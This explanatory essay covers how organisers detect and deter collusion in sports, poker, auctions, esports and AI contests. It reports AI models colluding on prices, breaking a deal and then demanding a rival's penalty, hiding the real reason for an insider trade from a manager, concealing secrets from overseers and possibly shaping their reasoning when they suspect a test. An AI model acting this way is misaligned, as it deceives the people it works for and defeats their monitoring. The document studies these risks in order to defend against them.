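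Trainees in the lower divisions provide another test of whether effort explains the results. They fight seven bouts per tournament, and their fourth win brings the same kind of jump in rank, but those who needed it won no more often than expected. They have less money at stake and are unlikely to meet the same opponent at the next tournament to return a favour.

Wrestlers who knew about these tests could evade them by rigging bouts earlier in the tournament, or by paying for a win in cash instead of losing the next meeting in return. An excess of wins across thousands of bouts also doesn't show which ones were rigged. To punish a wrestler, an organiser needs evidence about a particular bout, such as a message agreeing on its result.

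### Short draws among Soviet chess players

Chess players can help each other without either losing a game. WashU's *Soviets had Cold War chess cartel* (2006) explains that Soviet players who agreed to quick draws among themselves would be fresher for their games against foreigners. At a 1952 qualifying tournament in Saltsjöbaden, Sweden, the five Soviet entrants drew all ten of their games against each other. *Collusion and Consequences* (2010), a world championship blog post, reports that only one of these games lasted more than 22 moves. The Soviet players took all five qualifying places, the fifth on a tie-break against three other players.

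Moul and Nye (2009), in *Did the Soviets collude?*, compared international qualifying chess tournaments with Soviet national ones, where Soviet players had no foreigners to collude against. They found that the results were consistent with deliberate draws between Soviet players, but not with normal competition. They also simulated the five tournaments from 1950 to 1962 that chose a challenger for the world title, all of which Soviet players won. In the simulations, the probability of such a sweep was 60% with collusion and 25% without it. Their 2006 draft had put the probability with collusion at 75%.

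The Soviet players' sweep is weak evidence of collusion by itself, because it is only 2.4 times as likely with collusion as without. It would raise an initial 50% probability of collusion to about 71%. How the players treated each other is better evidence.

*Calculating Collusion* (2010), a later post on the world championship blog, objects to the ratings that Moul and Nye used in their draft. These ranked the American Samuel Reshevsky above Vasily Smyslov in 1953, although Smyslov had won four of their postwar games, drawn nine and lost none. Soviet and Western players rarely met, so their ratings may not have been on the same scale. This casts doubt on the draft's estimate that collusion cut Reshevsky's chance of winning the 1953 tournament from 27% to 8%. A comparison of how Soviet players treated each other at home and abroad is less affected.

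Hankin (2020), in *A generalization of the Bradley–Terry model for draws in chess*, used only the scores from the 1962 tournament in Curaçao, without ratings. The model treats a draw as a win for an imaginary third player, whose strength measures how readily the real players draw. Hankin found evidence of collusion with a *p*-value below 0.00001, meaning that honest play would rarely produce a pattern this strong. But Bobby Fischer had already accused three Soviet players of colluding there, so the tournament was not an independent test of the suspicion.

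Players who wanted to avoid detection could play longer games towards a prearranged draw, though they would save less energy. Two tired or cautious players may also take a quick draw without arranging it beforehand. Testimony or written instructions about particular games would be a much better basis for a penalty than the number of draws.

### Why most flagged pairs may be innocent

The sumo and chess studies follow the same logic. An investigator works out what results to expect from honest play, finds a pattern that collusion would explain better, and tests for that pattern in results that were not used to find it. In the Fantoni–Nunes bridge case, investigators tested the alleged code on the seven matches that nobody had used to find it.

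How much a pattern should change the investigator's mind depends on how common it is among honest contestants:

odds of collusion after the test = odds before the test × (probability of the pattern with collusion / probability without it).

Suppose 10 of 10,000 pairs are colluding, and a test catches 90% of colluding pairs but also flags 1% of honest ones. The test is 90 times as likely to flag a colluding pair as an honest one. The table shows the results when an organiser applies the test, then retests the flagged pairs on new matches.

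| | Pairs | Flagged once | Flagged twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluding | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 99.9 | 1.0 |
| Share of flagged pairs that are colluding | | 8% | 89% |

After one test, only about nine of the 109 flagged pairs are guilty, so an organiser who punished all of them would punish about 100 innocent pairs. The second test helps this much only if honest pairs fail it independently of the first. Two honest players whose styles resemble collusion may fail both times for the same reason, and running the test again on the original matches would add no new evidence.

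The starting odds matter as much as the test. If a credible witness had accused one of the flagged pairs before the test, and the organiser had put the probability of guilt at 50%, the same result would raise it to about 99%. A test is therefore much more useful for checking a specific accusation than for searching a large field.

### Searching for a coalition

Some coalitions fix several matches, none of which looks suspicious on its own. In the German football scandal of 1971–72, 52 players from nine teams manipulated 18 matches to affect promotion and relegation. In *Detecting Manipulation in Cup and Round Robin Sports Competitions*, Russell and van Beek developed a program that looks for a plan connecting such matches.

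Suppose A wants to win a 16-team knockout but would lose the final to the favourite, F. Only D can beat F, and D would normally lose to X in the first round and Y in the second. X and Y both lose to D on purpose. D then eliminates F in the semi-final, and A beats D in the final. Neither A nor F plays in either of the thrown matches.

The program starts with an expert's view of who should beat whom and lists the upsets, the matches that the weaker team won. It then looks for a group of teams whose upsets form an efficient plan. Every thrown match adds to the risk of detection, so colluders should throw as few as possible and revise the plan if an unexpected result ruins it. After each round, the program checks whether the group's upsets fit the shortest plan still available.

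Russell and van Beek tested the program on 2,000 simulated knockout tournaments modelled on American college basketball, half of which had a hidden coalition. Its accuracy rose from 77% with 16 teams to 94% with 256. When a coalition existed, the program often listed innocent groups as well, sometimes thousands in the largest tournaments. Russell and van Beek therefore ranked the groups by how surprising their upsets were. With 128 teams, the real coalition was among the top ten 95% of the time.

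In simulated round robins, the program's accuracy ranged from 88% to 100%, and it usually listed only one or two groups. It also found a few small groups in 40 Grand Slam tennis tournaments, but Russell and van Beek did not consider these suspicious because they involved only top players losing to other top players.

The simulations overstate the method's accuracy, because the hidden coalitions planned their throws just as the program assumed. Honest knockouts also often contain upsets that look planned. The program found no coalition in 47% to 87% of them, depending on size, so it raised false alarms in 13% to 53%. Even at the 13% rate, if one tournament in 100 were fixed and the program caught it, there would be about 13 false alarms for each fixed tournament it caught.

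A coalition could hide by throwing a match it did not need to throw. Russell and van Beek's program can allow for a few such matches, but more innocent groups will then also fit the pattern of collusion. The program gives investigators a list of matches to review. A penalty would need evidence from the matches, such as footage of players not trying, or evidence of payments between the teams.

### Measuring who helps whom in poker

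Poker investigators can't identify colluders by who wins, since skilled honest players also win and weak colluders may lose. *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) instead measures how much each player's actions help or harm the others. A computer strategy estimates each player's expected winnings before and after every action. The method attributes the change to whoever acted, and attributes changes caused by the deal to chance. Adding up the changes from each player's actions over a hand gives a table like this one, based on an example in the paper.

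| Effect on | A's actions | B's actions | C's actions | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
| **B** | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
| **C** | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

The paper prints C's effect on A as +2, but its own totals require +1, because one player's gains are the others' losses.

A's and B's actions helped each other and hurt C, although the pair do not look like successful colluders because C won the hand with good cards. A's actions helped B by 8 and hurt C by 5, a difference of 13. B's actions helped A by 13 and hurt C by 7, a difference of 20. Adding these differences gives the pair a score of 33. The same calculation gives −14 for A and C and −19 for B and C.

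The method averages the scores over many hands because a single hand is weak evidence. Mazrooei and colleagues built 14 programs, including two pairs of colluders, and had every possible group of three play a million hands of a simplified version of Texas hold'em. They report that the scores can identify the colluders. The weaker pair lost money overall, so a search for unusually large winners would have missed it. Some of the programs always helped whoever sat on a particular side of them, to test whether the method could tell bad play from deliberate help.

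Bonjour et al. (2022), in *Information Theoretic Approach to Detect Collusion in Multi-Agent Games*, use mutual information, the amount that one player's action reveals about another's. This measure does not depend on who benefits. In rock-paper-scissors, it is zero if two players choose independently and about 1.6 bits, the maximum, if they always match and choose each move equally often. Bonjour et al. report that it gives a good indication of collusion in both rock-paper-scissors and poker. However, innocent players can also act alike if they use the same strategy or react to the same public information.

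Colluders could help each other less often, or take turns within a larger group so that no pair stands out, but either tactic would reduce each pair's gain. Mazrooei and colleagues present their scores as a way to decide whom to investigate first. A site would have a much stronger case for banning a pair if it also found shared accounts, payments between the players or messages about their hands.

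### Screening bids for public contracts

Firms bidding for a contract can agree beforehand on who will win. Duggan and Levitt describe a 1993 study by Porter and Zona of construction companies that did this for state highway contracts. The companies met before the auction and chose a serious bidder, and the others then submitted higher bids.

Such agreements can be visible in the bids. In the made-up example below, five firms bid for a contract, and the lowest bid wins.

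| | Bids, in thousands of dollars | Standard deviation as share of average | Gap between the two lowest bids, relative to the average gap between losing bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing firms | 100, 105, 110, 115, 120 | 7.2% | 1 |
| Colluding firms | 114, 120, 121, 122, 123 | 2.9% | 6 |

Colluding firms' losing bids are close together because nobody means to win with them, and the chosen firm's bid is clearly lower so that it is sure to win. A screen can look for either pattern across many auctions, or for rotation, in which firms take turns winning.

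Idowu and colleagues describe research in which machine-learning programs combined such measures and reliably separated rigged auctions from competitive ones in past cartel cases. Some programs trained on one country's cases also worked in others, and newer screens still helped when only some bidders were colluding. These results are encouraging, but past cases include only cartels that authorities caught, and cartels that disguised their bids better may look different.

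Honest bids can also produce these patterns. Firms with similar costs submit similar bids, and a firm that has just won a large contract may be too busy to compete for the next one, which looks like rotation. A cartel that knew how the screen worked could evade it by spreading its losing bids more widely. Authorities therefore use screens to choose which firms to investigate. Before imposing a fine, they would want emails, testimony or drafts showing that the firms had discussed their bids.

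### What AI contestants write

The messages that AI contestants exchange can be direct evidence of an agreement, but they don't prove that anyone kept it. In the vending-machine contest, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the price agreement it had proposed. A lack of suspicious messages doesn't prove innocence either. Idowu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models hid secrets in ordinary-looking text so that an overseer could not detect them. An evaluator needs to compare the messages with what the contestants then did.

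Many models also write out their reasoning before acting. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks a model's own explanation as weaker evidence than logs of its actions, and much weaker than evidence the model does not control. In one experiment the paper describes, GPT-4 acted as a trader and received an inside tip. It usually traded on the tip and then hid the real reason from its manager.

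In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested whether written reasoning reveals collusion. They ran nine models in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues used. Two copies of a model competed for 300 rounds and explained each price they set. Another model listed the causes mentioned in the explanations, such as "my rival's price affects mine", and Lee and Park compared this list with statistical links between the actual prices, demand and profits. A faithfulness score of 1 means a perfect match. They also checked whether the explanations sounded as cooperative or competitive as the prices were.

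Four models earned more than the competitive profit on average. The table uses the same profit scale as before, where 0 is full competition and 1 is perfect collusion.

| Model | Profit gain | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 colluded the most and openly stated its intent to cooperate, but its account of what drove its prices matched the data poorly. GPT-5 gave the most accurate account but still kept prices above the competitive level. Across all nine models, Lee and Park found no significant relationship between collusion and faithfulness, meaning how accurately a model explained its prices. With three sellers, Sonnet and GPT-5 again had the highest profit gains, at 0.36 and 0.27, and GPT-5 was again the most faithful. The difference between their profit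 gains means little because Sonnet's results varied so much between runs.

Sonnet's low faithfulness score may be partly a result of its success. The statistical test checks whether changes in one price help predict changes in another. Two sellers that earn 98% of the possible gain must keep their prices close to the monopoly level most of the time, which leaves few changes to analyse. Sonnet could therefore have scored low even if it was watching its rival as closely as it claimed.

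Lee and Park conclude that reading a model's reasoning is not enough by itself to prevent collusion. Their results support this, but not the stronger claim in the paper's subtitle that such monitoring "cannot detect collusion", because anyone who read Sonnet's reasoning for signs of intent could have found them. It would be a mistake to clear GPT-5 because its explanations were accurate, or to treat inaccurate explanations as a sign of collusion. Contestants that expect someone to read their reasoning may also learn to omit their intent, so an innocent-looking transcript is weaker evidence than an incriminating one.

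### Changing a move or a partner

An evaluator who can rerun a contest can look for collusion without relying on what the contestants write, by taking over one contestant for a single round and seeing how the others respond. In a contest between vending machines, for example, the evaluator could cut one machine's price by a cent. If its rivals only match the cut, they may simply be competing. If they start a costly price war and then return to the old price together, they may be enforcing an agreement. The evaluator should also try raising the price, because most of the pricing programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested cut their prices even after a rival raised its own, when there was no undercutting to punish.

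Lee and Park suggest a similar test, in which an evaluator presents a model with hypothetical moves by a rival. They warn that it may fail if the model realises it is being tested and adjusts its reasoning.

Replacing the partner tests more directly whether a contestant gives one opponent special treatment. Suppose A loses to B in 80 of 100 reruns, but to an equally strong stranger in only 50 of 100. If A treated both alike, a gap this large would appear about once in 100,000 attempts. The evaluator can then find out how A recognises B. If A still loses as often after B takes a new name, A is not relying on the name. If A loses more often to the stranger once the stranger copies B's opening moves, those moves are probably a signal, like the ones the Southampton programs used.

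Investigators need many reruns because language models can give different outputs for the same input. In one study that Ren and colleagues describe, leading models gave repeatable results on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time. Ren and colleagues also describe a simpler version of the replacement test for trading agents. An investigator reruns a decision with and without one piece of information, such as a false headline, to see whether that information caused the trade.

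A difference between partners can still be innocent. B's style may exploit a weakness in A's, so the evaluator should include strangers who play like B. Programs that learned together may also coordinate because they adapted to each other in training, which may be why the pricing programs did badly with unfamiliar partners. Colluders could make detection harder by helping each other only occasionally, or only in games that decide a prize. No test can recognise every colluding program from its code, but the evaluator only needs reruns to show how particular programs behave in a particular contest.

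Even a convincing rerun may not show who is responsible. Idowu and colleagues point out that coordination is extremely difficult to trace to particular parts of a model or its training. If A deliberately loses only to B, the evaluator has good reason to doubt both scores. To penalise the owners, it would also need evidence that they planned or knew about the arrangement, such as instructions in a prompt, shared code containing the signal, or messages between the two teams.

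## Deterring collusion by design and by penalty

Screens and reruns catch colluders after they have played. An organiser can also design the contest so that colluders have less to gain, or find it harder to recognise, help and trust each other. Most of these remedies make the contest a slightly worse test of what it is meant to measure.

### Leaving less to gain

If the organiser scores every contestant against the same reference opponents, nobody can help a partner by losing to it. But the ranking then measures only how well contestants beat those opponents. A contestant that beats all of them may still lose to its rivals, and partners can still tell each other how to beat the reference opponents. An organiser who cares about play between contestants can also score them in a league against each other, and investigate any contestant that does much better in the league than against the reference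 opponents.

A cap on entries limits the number of helpers. In the Cambridge Connect-4 contest, three people entered 30 programs, and their best program finished 43 points ahead of the best outsider. With one entry each, they would have had one Fox and two helpers. By Murdoch and Zieliński's formula, that Fox would have finished eight points behind a strong outsider if the same six weak outsiders had taken part. But a cap also stops honest entrants from trying several ideas, and it works only if the organiser knows who owns each entry. For example, the Romanian student invented by Slany and Kienreich would have passed as a separate person.

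Other rules reduce the gain from collusion in particular contests. Some football tournaments schedule the last matches at the same time, and the Ladder leaderboard reveals less to people who make many submissions.

### Hiding partners and blocking help

Random pairings make it less likely that partners will meet. If 40 contestants each play ten opponents drawn at random, two partners have a 10/39 chance of meeting, or about 26%. Random pairings also make results depend more on luck, because some contestants draw stronger opponents than others.

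Idowu and colleagues suggest giving AI agents names that change over time, so they can't form stable partnerships. Partners may still recognise each other by their moves, as the Southampton programs did. Shorter matches would make such recognition less useful. A seven-move signal leaves 193 rounds for helping a partner in a 200-round match, but only 13 in a 20-round match. But short matches are a poor test of how contestants adapt to each other.

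Putting contestants on separate computers, with no shared files, payments or free-form messages, blocks the most direct kinds of help. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents may instead signal through the timing or order of their actions. Isolation also prevents negotiation, which is a drawback if the contest is meant to test that skill.

Giving each contestant different questions makes copied answers useless, but it also makes comparisons less precise. Suppose two models each answer 400 questions and get 80% right. If they answer different questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. If they answer the same questions and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 2.0 points. To get the same precision with different questions, the organiser would have to give each model 800.

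An organiser can also choose who plays together. Keppo and colleagues found that mixed algorithms usually coordinated less well, which is a reason to avoid matching copies of one model with each other.

### Making partners harder to trust

Colluding contestants need to see whether their partners are keeping the deal. Idowu and colleagues explain that regulators often recommend sealed bids because a cartel member can then undercut its partners and win the contract before they notice.

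Delayed results have a similar effect. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can sustain cooperation if *δ*, the probability of another round, is at least 1/2. If they learn each other's moves and their own points only after every fifth round, a player can defect five times before the partner responds. Cooperation then requires *δ*⁵ ≥ 1/2, so *δ* must be at least 0.87. This delay would not have prevented cooperation in Axelrod's second tournament, where *δ* was above 0.99. Delays also prevent honest players from learning during the match.

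### How large a penalty has to be

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a simple condition for deterrence:

*pS* ≥ Δ*π*,

where Δ*π* is the gain from colluding, *p* is the probability that the evidence leads to a penalty, and *S* is the colluder's loss if it does. If colluding gains a contestant $10,000 and organisers punish one colluder in five, the penalty must cost at least $50,000. Taking back the $10,000 would be enough only if they caught every colluder.

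Uncertain proof weakens deterrence because it lowers *p*. An organiser who notices half of all collusion but can prove only 40% of those cases punishes 20% of colluders. An organiser who accepts weaker proof punishes more colluders, but also more honest contestants. If an honest contestant is punished with probability *f*, honesty lowers the chance of punishment only by *p* − *f*, and the condition becomes (*p* − *f*)*S* ≥ Δ*π*.

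| Colluders punished | Honest contestants punished | Smallest penalty that deters a $10,000 gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | $20,000 |
| 20% | 0% | $50,000 |
| 20% | 5% | $67,000 |
| 10% | 5% | $200,000 |

In the last row, honest contestants lose an average of $10,000 each to mistaken penalties, as much as a colluder gains. It is therefore better to improve the evidence than to make the penalty harsher. An organiser can also take away only so much. A ban costs a player only future earnings, so it has little effect on someone about to retire.

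### A race to confess

Leniency, a reduced penalty for the first colluder who reports the others, makes collusion more likely to be proved because it gives colluders a reason to provide evidence. Idowu and colleagues cite the truck manufacturer MAN, which avoided a European fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel.

Suppose two partners have each gained $10,000, the penalty is $30,000, and the organiser has a 10% chance of proving the case without a report. The first to report pays nothing, and the report is enough to convict the other. If both rush to report, each has an even chance of being first. The table shows a contestant's expected penalty.

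| | Partner stays silent | Partner reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| **Report** | $0 | $15,000 |

Each contestant does better by reporting, whatever the partner does. Two contestants who foresee this should not collude, because they would each gain $10,000 and then expect to lose $15,000. Without leniency, a contestant who reported would pay the full $30,000, so both would stay silent.

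The race to report is less certain if the partners expect to collude again. Reporting a silent partner saves only $3,000, which may be less than the future profits from the partnership. A cash reward for reporting would help, but if it exceeded $10,000, two partners could profit by colluding and taking turns reporting each other, because their $20,000 in gains plus the reward would be more than the single $30,000 penalty.

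Reports can start cases that match results might not trigger, even when no reward is promised. According to rdy.gg's *ESIC hands lifetime ban to coach Vintage and five-year ban to DarkMago* (2026), the case that led to both bans began when someone reported a corrupt approach during the Esports World Cup in July 2026.

Idowu and colleagues propose a leniency program for AI agents. The first agent to abandon a collusive pattern and hand over its logs would escape punishment and keep its earnings, while agents that reported later would earn less. They also suggest separate whistleblower agents, rewarded only for finding collusion.

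Banerjee (2023) proposes a rule for pricing agents in which the organiser guarantees the revenue of the first seller to cut a collusive price. The guarantee pays out only if the other sellers then cut their own prices to punish that seller. In theory, every seller rushes to cut first, prices become competitive, and the organiser never has to pay. The rule works if sellers keep prices high because they fear a price war. It would be much less effective against pricing programs that charge high prices because they never learned that undercutting is profitable.

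False reports are a bigger problem with AI agents, because an agent's account of what happened may be hard to check. In the July vending-machine contest, GPT-5.6 Sol broke its price agreement with Claude Opus 5, then demanded that Claude be penalised. An organiser who rewarded every accusation would encourage more like this one, but ignoring them all, as the simulated management did, gives colluders no reason to fear being reported. Idowu and colleagues add that an agent may collude without representing its actions as collusion, in which case it has nothing to confess.

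### Warnings, damages and a new competitor

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three ways of lowering the prices set by two copies of the model DeepSeek-V3.1. The market was the one Calvano and colleagues used, with a competitive price of $1.47 and a monopoly price of $1.92. Each run lasted 300 periods, and Garra measured prices over the last 50.

One remedy warned sellers in the prompt that the market was being monitored. Another reduced a seller's profit by its expected damages, which were the probability of detection times the seller's accumulated overcharges. The sellers were not told the formula and saw only their reduced profits. The last remedy added a third seller that chose random prices around $1.47.

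The table shows the results with the prompt that had produced higher prices in Fish and colleagues' experiments. The price index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Remedy | Average price | Price index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | $1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | $1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Random competitor | $1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

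The last row uses a lower competitive price, about $1.38, because a third seller increases competition. That added competition would probably lower prices somewhat on its own, so the result doesn't show that the newcomer broke up any coordination.

The damages nearly restored competition. Garra found no clear sign in the sellers' written plans that they had noticed the regulator, so they seem to have responded to lower profits rather than to a threat. An evaluator copying this approach would need to know the competitive price, which is easy to calculate in a simulated market but rarely known elsewhere.

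With only one model and seven runs per prompt, the ranking of the remedies is more informative than the exact figures. Garra's significance tests compare the two prompts under each remedy, rather than each remedy with no remedy. The difference between prompts was no longer significant with the warning or with the damages, but there were too few runs to show that it had disappeared.

### A written ban against enforced rules

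Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran a larger experiment in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms run by language models could each make two products. They could collude by dividing the market, each specialising in one product.

Some pairs played without rules, and others had a written ban on collusion in their prompts. For a third group, a program enforced the rules by monitoring the firms' output and market shares. It first issued a warning, then imposed fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of a round's profit, and it could suspend a firm. Firms could earn relief from these penalties by returning to competitive behaviour. Each condition had 90 runs, spread across three single models and three mixed pairs.

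| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion level, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (level 4) | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the average level of collusion by about 1.3 standard deviations compared with no rules, and the level fell for all six model combinations. The written ban had inconsistent effects. It lowered the average for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60.

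The threat of a fine alone was rarely enough to deter collusion. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, almost five per run. It was designed to limit false accusations, and refused 244 suspension requests because the suspicious behaviour had not lasted long enough.

Two features of the experiment make the benefit of fines less certain. The firms under enforced rules also received a notice every round with their status and advice on how to recover, while the written ban never changed, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the fines from that of the reminders. The program also looked for some of the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, including specialisation and concentrated market shares. Firms could have avoided both patterns by making equal amounts of each product while jointly producing too little. The 16% fall in profit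 suggests that competition increased, but the fines themselves may account for part of the fall.

Penalties look more reliable than warnings and instructions, though these can also help. Garra's warning cut the price index by more than half, and Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. In an experiment that Idowu and colleagues describe, Q-learning programs stopped colluding almost completely when the penalty for above-average prices was large enough.

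### The esports bans of 2026

Several esports rulings in 2026 raised questions about whether penalties were proportionate and consistent. The most severe penalties were for betting or outside information, not for collusion among rivals.

| Case | Offence | Collusion among rivals? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUBG, December 2024 | Two teams agreed to exchange landing spots | Yes | Two points each |
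| PUBG, May 2026 | Attempted match-fixing by four teammates | Unclear | Ban until the end of 2027 |
| *Eternal Return*, July 2026 | Two teams helped each other survive | Yes | Loss of one round's points |
| PUBG, September 2026 | Two players watched rivals' streams | No | Life |
| *Delta Force*, October 2026 | Two players watched outside broadcasts | No | Six months |
| NOMERCY, October 2026 | Match manipulation linked to a bet | No | Three years to life |

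The *Counter-Strike 2* team NOMERCY lost four matches on 28 March 2026. white.market's *ESIC Suspends NOMERCY After $57K Multi-Bet* describes a screenshot of a $57,000 bet that NOMERCY would lose all four by at least ten rounds, with a possible payout of about $4.5 million. Five people sharing such a payout would get almost $900,000 each. If they had a 50% chance of being caught, a ban would deter them only if it cost each of them about $1.8 million, and it is hard to make a ban that costly for players outside the top tier. Bookmakers may do more to remove the motive by refusing to pay suspicious bets.

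On 15 October the Esports Integrity Commission (ESIC) banned one player for life, two for five years and two for three years, as Mullan (2026) reports in *ESIC Hands NOMERCY's 2xplayN Lifetime CS2 Ban*. ESIC gave the player known as 2xplayN three years in light of his detailed answers, the records he had handed over and his youth. A day later, it extended his ban to life because he had posted pictures of what appeared to be cash and commented on betting payouts and returning to competition. ESIC did not conclude that the money came from match-fixing.

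ESIC had good reason to punish conduct that made light of its ruling. But it punished the player far more heavily for the posts than for the manipulation itself, which is hard to defend as proportionate. The change could also discourage other players from confessing if they doubt that a reduced penalty will last.

KRAFTON, the South Korean publisher of the battle royale game *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, imposed the PUBG life bans. *Vietnamese PUBG stars Himass, TanVuu handed lifetime bans as ruling sparks backlash* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reports that KRAFTON found two players had used rivals' live streams to guide their decisions at an exhibition event. Some participants said they had been told this was allowed. KRAFTON denied authorising it but admitted that its guidance had been unclear. *PUBG đối mặt làn sóng tẩy chay ngày càng lớn* (Khải Minh, 2026) reports a formal appeal by the esports organisation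 Anyone's Legend, and *Báo Hàn Quốc khó hiểu khi PUBG lao đao* (Dân trí, 2026) reports that the dispute was still open in November.

Critics compared these bans with the six-month suspensions two South Korean players received for a similar offence, described in Tuoi Tre News' *South Korean gamers get 6-month suspensions* (2026). Those suspensions were for conduct in the final of a *Delta Force* tournament run by a different organiser, so they do not show that KRAFTON treated players unequally.

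KRAFTON's earlier rulings are a better comparison. PUBG Esports' *PMS 2026 Phase 1 Player Ban Announcement* (2026) gave four players bans of less than 20 months for attempted match-fixing in an official competition. PUBG Esports' *Tournament Ruling* (2024) deducted two points from each of two teams that had agreed during a match to exchange landing spots. It also quotes a rule that leaves the punishment for collusion to the organiser's sole discretion. A life ban for watching streams at an exhibition is hard to reconcile with either ruling, especially when the guidance was unclear.

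The *Eternal Return* case is the clearest example of collusion among rivals. According to the organisers' *Statement on Round 6 of the Lumia Rivals Cup*, one team held back while another recovered from losing a player, and the second team then spent its own resources to help the first escape. The two had also chased a third team across the map, but the organisers did not base the penalty on this because they found such situations difficult to punish under the existing rules.

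The organisers cancelled both teams' points for the round and admitted that the line between teaming and strategy had been unclear. That was a fair response to a first offence under a vague rule, and it corrected the ranking. It would not deter teams in future, because a team that loses only the points it gained has nothing to lose by trying. They promised more detailed rules for the next season, which would justify a larger penalty.

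### Whom to punish when the contestant is a model

An organiser can cancel the run, lower the model's ranking or penalise its developer. Each requires different evidence.

To cancel a run, the organiser needs only good reason to think the score is unreliable. Cancelling corrects the measurement, but it doesn't deter a model that starts the next run with no memory of the last. It can also take away an innocent contestant's good result, so the organiser should replay the game with a different partner instead of deleting it.

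A penalty on a model's ranking affects its developer's reputation and gives the developer a reason to train the next version differently. Organisers should impose it only when a pattern of collusion recurs in new games. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could escape such a penalty by changing a model slightly and entering it under a new name. An organiser could prevent this by attaching the record to the developer's account, but the new version may collude less, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in the vending-machine contest. A new version should therefore have to pass additional tests instead of inheriting the old version's penalty.

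Banning the developer requires evidence that its staff planned the collusion or ignored clear warnings of it. Idowu and colleagues warn that a penalty without such evidence can be arbitrary, because the model may have learned to collude even though no one intended it to.

### A design for a multi-model arena

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare six models, each from a different developer, in a vending-machine contest with three sellers per game. The evaluator should state in the written rules whether sellers may agree on prices, divide up products or pay each other, and what happens if they do. If the contest is meant to include deal-making, the evaluator should allow it and say so when publishing the ranking.

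Each model first plays a set of control runs alone against two reference sellers that never collude. These runs have no messages, and no rival can influence the score. They also show what prices the model charges when it has no partner to collude with.

The models then play each other. Six models can form 20 groups of three, and each group plays six games, for a total of 120. Every model plays 60 games, including 24 with each rival. The models get new names and empty memories for each game. They can send messages in only half of the games, so the evaluator can measure how much the messages contribute.

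This schedule can show whether A does unusually well when B is present. If a model's balance typically varies by $2,000 from game to game, A's average with B would have to differ from its average without B by at least about $1,050 to stand out from luck. The threshold would be higher after allowing for B's effect on everyone else and for the 15 pairs being tested. A price agreement like the one in the earlier water example, worth $12.60 a day to each seller, would add about $4,600 over a year and be easy to detect. Smaller favours would often go unnoticed. If all six models colluded in every game, no pair would stand out, but their prices would still be higher than in the control runs.

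The evaluator then has to decide whether to impose fines during the games. Suppose a monitoring program catches collusion on half of the days when it happens and wrongly fines honest sellers on 5% of days. A fine of at least $28 a day would then make the water agreement unprofitable. But fines would hide how the models behave when nobody enforces the rules. An evaluator who wants to see that behavior should leave the fines out, publish the rate of collusion separately, and base the main ranking on the control runs.

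If fines are used, the first seller to report an agreement should be exempt, provided the logs confirm its account. A seller whose accusation the logs contradict should be fined. A person should review the evidence before the evaluator cancels a run, and a model's ranking should be penalized only after the pattern appears again in new games.

After the contest, the evaluator publishes the rules, messages, prices, payments and penalties so that developers can challenge a decision and other researchers can look for collusion the evaluator missed. Publishing these records also gives future colluders examples of what went undetected. The evaluator can reduce this risk by changing the monitoring program's exact thresholds between rounds and keeping some test games private, but outsiders then cannot check everything.
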